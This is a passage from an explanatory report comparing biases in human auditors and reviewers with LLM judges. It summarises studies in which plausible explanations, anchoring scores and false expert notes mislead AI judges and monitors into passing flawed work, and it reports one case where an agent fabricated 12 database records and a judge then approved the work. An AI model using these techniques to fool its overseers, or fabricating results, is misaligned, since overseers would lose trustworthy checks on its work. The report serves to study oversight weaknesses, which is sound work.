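A positive result can also make a research paper more convincing. In 2010, Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers a fabricated manuscript with planted errors. One version reported a positive result and the other reported no difference. Reviewers of the positive version found fewer of the errors, although both versions contained the same ones.

The introduction of a paper usually leads readers to expect that the treatment will work. If the result is positive, they have less reason to go back through the methods. If the paper finds no difference, they may wonder what went wrong, and the methods section is the obvious place to look.

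Part of the gap could have more innocent explanations. Some faults, such as having too few patients to detect an effect, matter more when a study finds nothing. Reviewers may also have noticed as many errors in the positive version but listed fewer because they wanted to accept the paper. That would fit Baxt's migraine experiment, in which the reviewers who recommended acceptance reported the fewest errors.

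An experiment like Emerson's is valuable because reviewers' preferences are hard to separate from everyone else's in a journal's normal records. *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias*, for example, analysed drug trials submitted to eight medical journals, but it evaluated the editorial process as a whole, not the reviewers' part in it.

### How explanations sway AI judges

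The closest AI counterpart to these experiments is *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). It tested 14 models that accept images as well as text, six of them proprietary models from Google and OpenAI and eight smaller open models. Each judge received an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The judges had no answer key, so they had to check the answer against the image.

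The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models see things that aren't there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 of them correctly and 96 incorrectly. Cai and colleagues kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation:

- **None:** the judge saw the answer alone.
- **Plain:** GPT-5.4 mini justified the answer after the fact.
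- **Reasoning:** the judge saw the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote while answering.
- **Persuasive:** GPT-5.4 mini rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery or threats.
- **Filler:** the text sounded thorough but didn't refer to anything specific in the image.
- **Mismatched:** the reasoning belonged to a different question in the same field.

If rejecting an answer counts as flagging it, the share of wrong answers rejected is the hit rate and the share of right answers rejected is the false alarm rate. The table gives averages over the 14 judges. (Cai and colleagues count acceptance as "yes", so the signs for c here are the reverse of theirs.)

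| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in d' | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | +0.04 | +0.39 |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | +0.09 | +0.45 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | +0.06 | +0.39 |
| Filler | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.05 | −0.95 |

When answers came with a plausible explanation, judges were more reluctant to reject them, right or wrong. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. Cai and colleagues use the term "plausibility capture" for this tendency to accept an answer more readily because it comes with a coherent explanation.

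The extra misses barely changed overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more right answers, and this offset most of the misses. In real use, accuracy could even improve. If only one answer in ten were wrong, the average rates with plain explanations would give an overall accuracy of 82%, up from 73%, even though judges would accept 70% of the wrong answers instead of 58%.

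On average, persuasion techniques didn't lead the judges to accept more wrong answers. Three language models, including one of the judges and the model that wrote the explanations, rated how much rhetoric each technique produced. Their ratings had no relation to how many wrong answers the judges accepted. Threats had the most rhetoric and densely presented information had the least, but they worked about equally well. A deceiver therefore doesn't need to be a skilled persuader, and a filter that looks for manipulative language would miss misleading explanations that work without it.

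The judges were not good at this task. Their average rates without explanations imply a d' of only about 0.5, and they answered just 52% of the questions correctly themselves. People who can't see the answer in an image might reasonably rely on someone else's account of it, so Cai and colleagues added 70 easy questions, of which the judges answered 93% correctly. GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers to these questions, with convincing reasoning. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers when they saw them alone and 77% when a persuasive explanation came with them.

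These deliberately wrong answers are the part of the study closest to deception, since the wrong answers in the main set were GPT-5.4 mini's ordinary mistakes. The effect was about half as large for the deliberate ones, so knowing the answer seems to protect a judge only partly.

### When an explanation is evidence

An explanation can be a good reason to accept an answer, because people who know what they are talking about can usually explain it. A teacher who gives credit for a clear derivation isn't being fooled, and some of the judges' shift could be rational for the same reason.

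Suppose that, in ordinary use, 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong answers come with a coherent explanation. A judge who thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 60% after seeing one. In this experiment, GPT-5.4 mini supplied an explanation for every answer, right or wrong, so an explanation was no evidence that the answer was right. A deceiver will also always supply one. A judge could therefore be wrong to apply a rule here that works well on honest answers.

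In the first of the two controls, filler made the judges slightly more willing to reject answers, so the mere presence of text that looks like an explanation didn't cause the leniency. In the second, mismatched reasoning made them reject far more answers, including more than half of the right ones. The judges must have read the explanations closely enough to notice whether they supported the answer.

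But the controls don't show that the judges checked the explanations against the image. Both results also fit a judge who only asks whether the explanation supports the answer, and an explanation written for a wrong answer can do that just as well. If the explanations had led judges to look more carefully at the image, judges should have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which would have raised d'. On average, d' didn't clearly rise. The 95% confidence interval for plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest benefit is still possible.

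The judges' reversals of their confident verdicts are harder to defend as rational. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when filler was added. If "definitely" meant 95% sure, the explanation would have to be 19 times as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one to bring the judge to even odds. An explanation that a model could write equally well for either should not change the judge's confidence that much. The judges may well use "definitely" too freely, but an operator who trusts that word would still be misled.

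The judges were still looking at the images. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 of the judges, discriminability fell in nearly every case. The explanation seems to have reduced the influence of the visual evidence without eliminating it.

The judges caught fewer wrong answers when the supposed evidence was pointed out to them. In a separate set of questions about everyday scenes, 12 of the judges rejected 73% of wrong answers when the answers came with no explanation and 57.5% when they came with a plain one. The rate fell to 50% when a red box marked the object that the answer named. The object really was in the scene, but it was the wrong one. A fraudulent report can likewise refer the reader to a genuine invoice that doesn't support the claim.

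### Which judges resisted

The averages hide large differences between the models:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | With plain explanation | Right answers rejected, no explanation | With plain explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 22.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 33.0% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
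| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8% | 26.0% | 27.4% | 9.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% | 10.4% | 19.0% | 4.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the only judges that rejected more wrong answers when shown a plausible explanation, but for different reasons. Gemini's criterion moved by about the same small amount for plausible explanations as for filler, which suggests that its judgments depended little on whether the explanation supported the answer. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its d' rose by 0.50 with plain explanations. Its d' also rose by 0.29 with filler, so the content of the explanation can't account for all of the gain.

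Luna's resistance didn't fully carry over to the everyday scenes. Adding a plain explanation lowered its rejection of wrong answers there from 75% to 71%, and Gemini's from 92.5% to 91%. The open models' rejection rates fell much more, by 20 points on average.

Stronger models may therefore be less vulnerable, and the strongest models of December 2026 were not among the 14. Cai and colleagues also ran the proprietary models with the least reasoning each company's interface allows, which may have made them easier to mislead. But six open models that reasoned step by step before giving their verdicts still rated wrong answers higher when an explanation accompanied them.

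For those six models, the effect was larger when the judge saw the answer and explanation as one continuous response than when it saw them under separate headings. Real documents usually combine the two as well. In an annual report, for example, claims and management's reasons for believing them appear together without labels.

### Prompts that help some judges

Cai and colleagues tested five short additions to the instructions given to ten of the judges, using the persuasive explanations. Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers raised its rejection rate for wrong answers by 25% on average, relative to the rate with explanations alone. Telling it to work out its own answer first raised the rate by 13%. The other three additions, such as a warning that the explanation might bias the judge, had smaller effects.

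The 25% increase is small in absolute terms because it starts from a low rate. If these ten judges resembled the full group, the better prompt would have raised the hit rate from about 30% to about 37%, still short of the 42% the judges achieved with no explanation. The results also varied greatly between models. The instruction to be conservative raised one model's rejection rate by 23 points, which more than cancelled the effect of the explanations, and lowered another's by one point.

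Hiding the explanation at first might be more reliable. The operator could ask for a verdict on the answer alone, then reveal the explanation and ask what in it, if anything, justifies changing the verdict. This would work for a proposed answer to a question about a chart. It would be much harder for a research paper, because a reader who hasn't seen the paper's reasoning may not understand its claims.

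### Length, references and tone

Judges can also respond to features of an answer that have little to do with its content. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) briefly summarizes a 2024 study by Guiming Chen and colleagues, which found that fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and AI judges. The study is one of the few to test humans and AI models on the same features, but its models are now old.

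Lukassen and colleagues compared two of the older models with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model picked the better of two answers. The researchers then changed one answer and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the question with both answers unchanged.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five of the 2026 models penalized them, despite instructions to ignore length. A deceiver who pads a document to impress one of these newer models would do worse, but so would an honest author who writes at length. Because this bias reversed within two years, findings about older AI judges may not hold for current ones.

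Fake references now seem to backfire as well. Lukassen and colleagues report this in most detail for eight decision models, which are mostly language models retrained to return a probability for each option instead of text. The typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer contained an invented citation, and fell to 41% when the better answer did. Adding a citation to the better answer also changed the verdicts of the ordinary 2026 models. Some of the citations were implausible, so penalising them may be reasonable. A test on real citations is needed to tell whether these models penalise fake references specifically or references in general.

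Emotional tone had the strongest effect on the decision models. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, though tone may not be the only cause, because the rewriting may also have made the answer less clear. When the researchers instead inserted a flaw into the better answer's argument, the typical model's probability for that answer fell by 0.83, as it should have.

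### Rhetoric in debates

People respond to some of the same features, even when an opponent can object. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models argue about who committed the crime in a detective story, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. AI researchers have proposed debates like this to help people supervise models, on the theory that an opponent will expose a false argument.

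In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic: extra length, technical jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. The facts of the story stayed the same, and the debaters could not invent evidence. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose a culprit.

The tactics shifted choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Moving the tactic from one side to the other would therefore change the share of people choosing a given suspect by about 17 points. Length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, followed by anchoring at 9.2, jargon at 7.2 and fallacies at 7.1. None of the four effects was statistically significant by itself, and the study found no evidence that they differed.

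The researchers first tried each biased debate on six language models, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the tactic and none moved away. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of a randomly chosen piece of jargon or padding. Tactics that moved at least one model also moved people on average, but this is weak evidence that people and models share a blind spot, because the researchers didn't try the rejected debates on people.

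Participants who noticed the tactic resisted it better. Only 30% correctly identified which side had used it. Of these, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the other participants. Because the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, some participants may have blamed the side they had already rejected.

People whose written reasons focused on physical evidence chose the right culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on factors such as motive or opportunity. A motive makes a story more coherent, but an innocent suspect can have one too. The difference doesn't prove that attending to physical evidence made people more accurate, because careful readers may be more likely both to focus on physical evidence and to choose correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence for each argument before they decide. This resembles what the successful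 audit partners did when they put management's figures into a standard form.

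## Leaning on earlier scores and verdicts

Reviewers often know someone else's judgment before they form their own. An auditor starts with the company's figures and last year's audit file, and an AI reviewer may receive a score from a cheaper model that screened the document first. An earlier number can pull the reviewer's estimate towards it, which is called anchoring. A suggested verdict can also cause confirmation bias, in which the reviewer looks for evidence that supports the verdict or gives that evidence too much weight.

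Suppose a company values its spare parts at $9 million, but sales records suggest they are worth $6 million. An anchored auditor starts at $9 million, adjusts down to $8 million and decides the company's figure is close enough. An auditor with confirmation bias has heard from a colleague that the stock is fine, so they take the full shelves as evidence of this and treat the obsolete parts as an exception.

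| Earlier judgment | How it can anchor an estimate | How it can bias the use of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaudited book values | The auditor adjusts the company's figure instead of making a separate estimate | The auditor looks for invoices that support the figure, and not for what it leaves out |
| Last year's working papers | Last year's error rate becomes the starting point for this year's | The auditor repeats the tests that found nothing last year |
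| A colleague's opinion | A supervisor's risk rating becomes the starting point | The auditor accepts innocent explanations sooner |
| A first-pass AI screen | The second model's score moves towards the first model's | The second model reads doubtful details in the way that fits the first verdict |

A deceptive manager writes the book values that auditors anchor on. A manager who deceived last year's auditors also benefits from their file, which records no problems.

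### Auditors and starting figures

Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, tested whether an arbitrary number could change auditors' estimates of how common fraud is. They asked some auditors whether significant fraud by executives occurred in more or fewer than 10 of every 1,000 companies audited by the large accounting firms, and asked others the same question with 200 instead of 10. All the auditors then gave their own estimates. According to Collins, in *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, the auditors given 10 estimated about a third as much fraud as the auditors given 200.

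The business scholar Max Bazerman repeats the exercise with students. He reports in *Judgment and Decision Making* that their estimates are about half as large after the low number as after the high one, yet most students say the number didn't affect them.

A mistaken estimate of the base rate could change how much fraud an auditor catches. Suppose one auditor believes that 1.5% of companies are fraudulent and another believes 4.5% are. Both have a d' of 2.6 and treat misses and false alarms as equally bad. If each sets the best threshold for their own estimate, the first will catch 38% of frauds and the second 55%. No experiment has tested whether anchoring an auditor's estimate of the base rate changes how much fraud they catch, and real auditors don't set their thresholds by formula.

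Some of the shift in such experiments may be reasonable, because an auditor could take a question about 200 companies in 1,000 as a hint that fraud is common. To discourage this, experimenters typically tell participants that the number was random, as *Anchoring effect* explains. But a company's book value is good evidence of the true value when the company is honest, so it is hard for an auditor to know how far to move away from it.

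Kinney and Uecker (1982) found anchoring when audit seniors did two ordinary audit tasks. One was analytical review, which compares a company's figures with what an auditor would expect. The other was compliance testing, which estimates from a sample how often the company's controls failed. Kinney and Uecker suggested that auditors should form their expectations without considering the book values. The American accounting institute's task force on sampling used the compliance testing results when it developed its audit sampling standard.

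An invented example shows why the order could matter. Past results and industry data suggest that a shop should have a gross margin of 30%, but its books show 36%. The auditor investigates any gap above four points. An auditor who works out the 30% first finds a six-point gap and investigates. An auditor who sees the 36% first might lower their expectation only to 33%, which leaves a gap of three points, too small to investigate. However, Simon's auditors gained nothing from writing down their expectations before they saw the year's ratios, so the advice may help less in practice than in theory.

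Seeing last year's results can sometimes weaken anchoring, because two conflicting figures can remind a reviewer that neither is certain. In *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement* (Presutti, 1995), auditors estimated a company's overall error rate from this year's sample. Adding the previous year's results appeared to make them anchor less on the sample, because they became less confident that its error rate was acceptable for the whole population.

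An earlier opinion of a person can influence a judgment much as an earlier number can. In a 2022 experiment by Holderness and colleagues, 124 auditors' first impressions of a client's staff influenced their judgments of risk, according to the American Accounting Association's *Impact of First Impressions and Supervisor Preferences on Auditor Risk Judgments*. Having a supervisor who preferred an effective audit reduced that influence. *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors’ Assessment of Client Risk* provides some evidence from outside the laboratory, reporting anchoring in auditors' assessments of real clients after controlling for how risky the clients were.

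It is less clear that knowing about anchoring protects people from it. Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021), in *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, found anchoring among 85 Swiss auditors, with a weaker effect among those who knew about such biases. Only 30% of the auditors did, and the evidence was weakest for judgments about whether a company could stay in business, according to Hunziker and Keimer's 2017 paper on the same experiment, *Anchoring and Adjustment Effects on Audit Judgements*. But the auditors who knew may also have been more careful in other ways. Bazerman notes that early research found awareness did little to reduce bias.

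More time might not help either. In four studies with 898 participants, Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found that hurried people ended up no closer to the number they started from. The traditional explanation of anchoring predicts that they would, because it holds that people start from the number and stop adjusting too soon.

### Scores shown to LLM judges

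*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of anchoring in LLM judges. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. The texts were answers of moderate to good quality, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions.

Each judge scored every text in three conditions. In the first, it saw only the task, the answer and the marking guide. In the second, it also saw a note that the answer was a revision. In the third, the anchored condition, the note also included the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. The judges didn't know the score was random. The table compares the anchored condition with the first.

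| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
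| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

The fall is statistically reliable for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, though it is tiny for two of the others. The study's 185,271 valid judgments are repeated scores of the same 20 texts, so they are much stronger evidence about those texts than about documents in general. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

The average effect in code review was only −0.05, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 in the other three categories. Perhaps a bug gives the judge something definite to score, but five texts are too few to establish that.

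The number itself may not have caused the fall. The anchored note also gave an attempt number, and the judge could tell from an earlier score below the pass mark that the answer had already failed. Two closer tests of GPT-4.1 gave conflicting evidence. In one, on a single creative text, its average score fell from 5.00 without a note to 4.36 with an earlier score, and it hardly mattered whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Here GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted more to the past failure than to the number.

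On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, which is the pattern anchoring should produce. If the relationship is linear, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the new one by about 0.8, and an earlier score of 3.9 lowered it by only about 0.05.

### Old labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a company's compliance system. People had labelled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it reviewed the messages without the older model's label, and 11.3% when it was shown that label.

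The older model had labelled the other 219 messages correctly, so the researchers attached a false earlier label to each. GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It had labelled 167 of them correctly without a note, but it switched 17 of those to the false label.

Warning the judge to disregard earlier scores worked on these messages but not on the numerical scores. With the warning, the false labels no longer reduced accuracy on the 219 messages, and GPT-4.1 changed seven of 163 correct verdicts to the false label. On the one summary used to test remedies for numerical anchoring, the results were worse:

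| Instructions to GPT-4.1 | Score without a note | Score with an earlier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Analyse each criterion step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning raised the anchored scores from 3.82 to 4.04, above the pass mark, but it raised the scores without a note by about as much, so the gap remained. An operator who compared only the anchored scores would mistakenly think the warning had helped. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant earlier judgments out of the prompt wherever the workflow allows.

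### The high score a deceiver would want

All the numerical anchors in this study were below the pass mark, because it imitated a system in which only rejected answers are reviewed again. The study therefore tested whether a low earlier score makes a judge too harsh. A deceiver would want a high earlier score that persuades the judge to pass a bad document.

A high score may not raise verdicts by as much as a low one lowers them, because part of the fall may have come from the judge learning that the answer had failed before. A high score could make the judge stop looking for faults, or have little effect on a judge that has already found a serious one.

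The false labels on the messages are closer to a favourable anchor. None of the 219 messages was compliant, and the researchers picked each false label at random from the two wrong ones, so about half of the false labels were probably "compliant". The published results combine these with the other false labels. A direct test would give the judge both deceptive and sound documents with earlier scores between 4 and 5.

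### A false note against the judge's own checks

An agentic judge has a better defence against someone else's verdict because it can check the work itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether agentic judges do so. Four judges reviewed other AI agents' attempts at tasks such as moving database records, sorting files or fixing software. Automatic checks supplied the right answers.

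Every judge first reviewed each of about 980 attempts three times without any outside opinion, and the majority verdict counted. It then reviewed them again with a note saying, without evidence, that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The verdict in the note was therefore correct only when the judge's majority verdict had been wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | How often notes must be right to break even |
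|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 49% |

Brown and colleagues' figure of "up to 40%" matches the plain average of Opus's reversal rates on the five datasets. Some individual results were worse. Qwen, for example, reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on database tasks. Sonnet's low rate may make it look more resistant to false notes than it is, because Sonnet produced the work in two of the five datasets and might have favoured it. On the other three, false notes overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 40% of Opus's.

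The last column is calculated from the counts, assuming that notes are right equally often whether the judge is right or wrong, and that a note agreeing with the judge changes nothing. Under these assumptions, Opus would lose accuracy overall unless at least two thirds of the notes were right. A good first-pass screen might be right more often than that on ordinary work, but a deceiver who can influence the screen will make it wrong on the deceptive documents it is meant to catch.

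Opus was the most accurate judge without notes, at 76%. If it were shown a false note in every case it had judged correctly, its accuracy would drop to 47%, the lowest of the four judges. A more capable judge is therefore not necessarily safer, though four judges are too few to show a trend, and they did not include the strongest models of December 2026.

### How the agentic judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues compared each judge's steps with and without the note, and sorted the harmful reversals into three failure modes.

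**Over-trust** means that the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it failed the work because the supposed expert had called it a failure. Sometimes the note led the judge to interpret the same facts more harshly. One agent called a Chinese fiddle in a museum a huqin, while the museum called it an erhu, which is a kind of huqin. The judge accepted the name in two of three runs without the note, but with the note it called the name an error and failed the work every time.

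**Hallucination** means that the judge invented a reason to agree. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then decided that the agent must have worked in the wrong folder, even though the judge's own check showed that the folder was the right one.

**Under-investigation** means the judge stopped too early. In the example from Brown and colleagues that comes closest to a missed deception, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up 12 records and analysed those. Without a note, the judge counted the records in the real tables, discovered the substitution and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When a note said the work was complete, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30 and never looked in the real tables. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own data, called this a minor concern and gave a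 score of 95.

Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet's. The other two models had more reversals of other kinds. These shares are uncertain because a panel of three language models classified most of the reversals. When three people classified 97 of them, the majority label was over-trust for 73%, under-investigation for 18% and hallucination for 9%. The panel had labeled 26 of the same 97 as hallucination, nearly three times as many as the people did.

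Over-trust is the hardest of the three problems to fix with better tools. The judge already has the decisive evidence, so another tool or a longer search won't supply what is missing. The two Claude judges reversed more often in reviews with more steps, while the other two judges reversed less often. The extra steps may not have caused the Claude judges' reversals, because ambiguous cases probably need more steps and are also easier to argue either way.

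### What gives a note its influence

To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 which types of error a failed attempt contained. They then measured how many previously unreported types it added after reading a note.

When Sonnet was told in a note that the errors were present, it added 65% of the remaining error types, compared with 22% when the note only flagged them for checking. It added 80% when the assertion was attributed to a domain expert, 62% when no source was named and 38% when it was attributed to an earlier LLM judge.

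A first-pass AI screen should therefore do less damage if it passes on questions to check instead of findings, though it will still do some. In the pass-or-fail task, even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for a remark from the confident expert.

Brown and colleagues also tried four remedies on Sonnet. The best was one line telling it that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. This cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but also the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30% to 12%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each requirement only cut the share of correct verdicts overturned to 16%. That makes sense if the usual problem is too much trust in the earlier review, because a judge can cite the right evidence and still defer to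 that review.

Losing these corrections matters less than it seems, because only about a third of the corrections across the four judges came from a useful new check. In another 29%, the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right. Asking the judge for a verdict before showing it the note, as an operator could also do with explanations, might keep the useful checks, but Brown and colleagues didn't test this.

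### False notes of failure and success

On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false notes of success did:

| Type of task | Sound work failed after a false note of failure | Flawed work passed after a false note of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
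| Software fixes | 21% | 36% |

One plausible reason is that a judge can find a debatable detail in almost any piece of work, as with the huqin, but has to explain away a particular fault to pass failed work. Software fixes may differ because the agents had often run tests that passed, which gave the judge a ready reason to approve the work.

Auditors seem to lean the other way, toward a clean verdict. In Hobson and colleagues' study, experienced auditors judged fraudulent companies less accurately than honest ones. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* argues that audit failures naturally result from the auditor-client relationship, even when the auditor is honest. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party biased people's judgments even when they had clear incentives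 to be objective. Participants' private judgments matched their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said. An AI judge has no client to keep, so it lacks this reason to prefer a clean verdict.

The contrast is incomplete, because Morris (1993), in *Analysis of Auditors’ Perceptions and Over‐reliance on Negative Information*, found that auditors started from a negative view and relied too much on negative information. The studies also measured different things, since Hobson and colleagues measured which verdict auditors preferred, while Brown and colleagues measured how easily a note changed a judge's verdict. A judge could be lenient without a note and still be easier to push towards failing work than towards passing it.

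The column on flawed work matters more for deception. When given false notes of success, the judges approved between 5% and 36% of the flawed work they had correctly rejected without them. The rate was highest on software fixes, the largest dataset.

### Labels for source and date

A label can influence a judge even when it gives no verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and to explain each choice briefly. They labelled each text with a source or a date, then swapped the labels and measured how much the choices shifted.

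| Preferred label | Texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | Answers | 30 points | 16 points |
| 2025 over 1950 | Stories | 16 points | 4 points |
| Expert over unknown source | Answers | 18 points | Not tested |
| Human over unknown source | Answers | 7 points | 3 points |
| Human over unknown source | Stories | 14 points | 6 points |
| Human over language model | Answers | 4 points | 6 points |
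| Human over language model | Stories | 16 points | 22 points |

With only 100 pairs in each test, shifts of a few points could be chance. Some of the larger shifts may be partly reasonable, because an explanation written in 1950 is more likely to be out of date. The preference for new texts was also stronger for factual answers than for stories. But the judge had the answer, which stayed the same when the date changed, and could have checked whether it was out of date.

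None of the judges' explanations mentioned the labels, citing reasons such as clarity or completeness instead. Bazerman's students also said that the number they had seen didn't affect their estimates. The judge in the customer-records case, by contrast, wrote that it was deferring to the expert, and an operator could find that by reading its reasoning. With GPT-4o and Gemini, only swapping the labels exposed their influence.

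## Seeing a problem and approving the document anyway

A reviewer can write down a serious problem and still approve the document. For example, an auditor might note that a large December sale has no delivery record, accept the manager's promise to find it, and sign the accounts.

*Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory* (Nolder and Kadous, 2018) separates sceptical judgments, such as rating the risk of misstatement as high, from sceptical actions, such as demanding more evidence. Better tools might help an auditor who overlooked the missing delivery record, but they would do little for one who noticed it and signed anyway.

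### What a fruitless suspicion costs

If the auditor chases the delivery record and it turns up, the auditor has spent hours and annoyed the client for nothing. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) tested how supervisors judge such an investigation. The experiment kept the staff member's sceptical judgments and actions the same and varied only whether the investigation found a misstatement. Supervisors gave worse evaluations when it didn't. According to the International Federation of Accountants, they did so even when the staff member had kept them informed and they had approved the extra work. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism: A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation* found the same pattern and suggests that supervisors may be reacting to the budget overruns that extra testing causes.

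Fraud is rare, so most reasonable suspicions turn out to be wrong, and a careful auditor under such a supervisor will get mostly bad evaluations. Even exposing a real fraud can hurt the auditor. Hobson and colleagues note that auditors who blow the whistle on a client lose that client half the time, and that US law excludes them from the payments it offers other whistleblowers.

Firms could reward auditors for well-founded doubts even when they find no problem, but this can backfire. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer) found in three experiments that rewarded auditors could become less sensitive to red flags on later tasks and less willing to report severe ones to their managers. According to NC State (2021), Brazel's university, auditors saw the reward as a better result than they had expected and then avoided risk. Rewards did increase scepticism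 when the supervisor gave them consistently.

### Hiding a doubt or no longer having one

Hobson and colleagues explain auditors' caution with two psychological theories. The first is that people test their beliefs in whatever way avoids the mistake with the worst consequences, which for an auditor is usually a false accusation. The second is motivated reasoning, in which people who prefer a conclusion look for faults in the evidence against it and readily accept the evidence for it, while still feeling objective.

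Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in a 2002 article, "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits", that this unconscious bias is a bigger problem than corruption. In one of their experiments, students playing auditors in a simulated company sale consistently favoured their clients, even though they were offered a reward for accuracy, CFO reported. The argument also draws on 139 auditors' answers to five short cases, according to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*. Real auditors have further reasons to favour the client. The company hires and pays them, and a bad audit would mostly hurt strangers, while people worry less about harming a statistical victim than a known one, as MIT Sloan Management Review explains. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* treats the article's claim that even honest auditors can't stay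 objective as an extreme conclusion and tests it.

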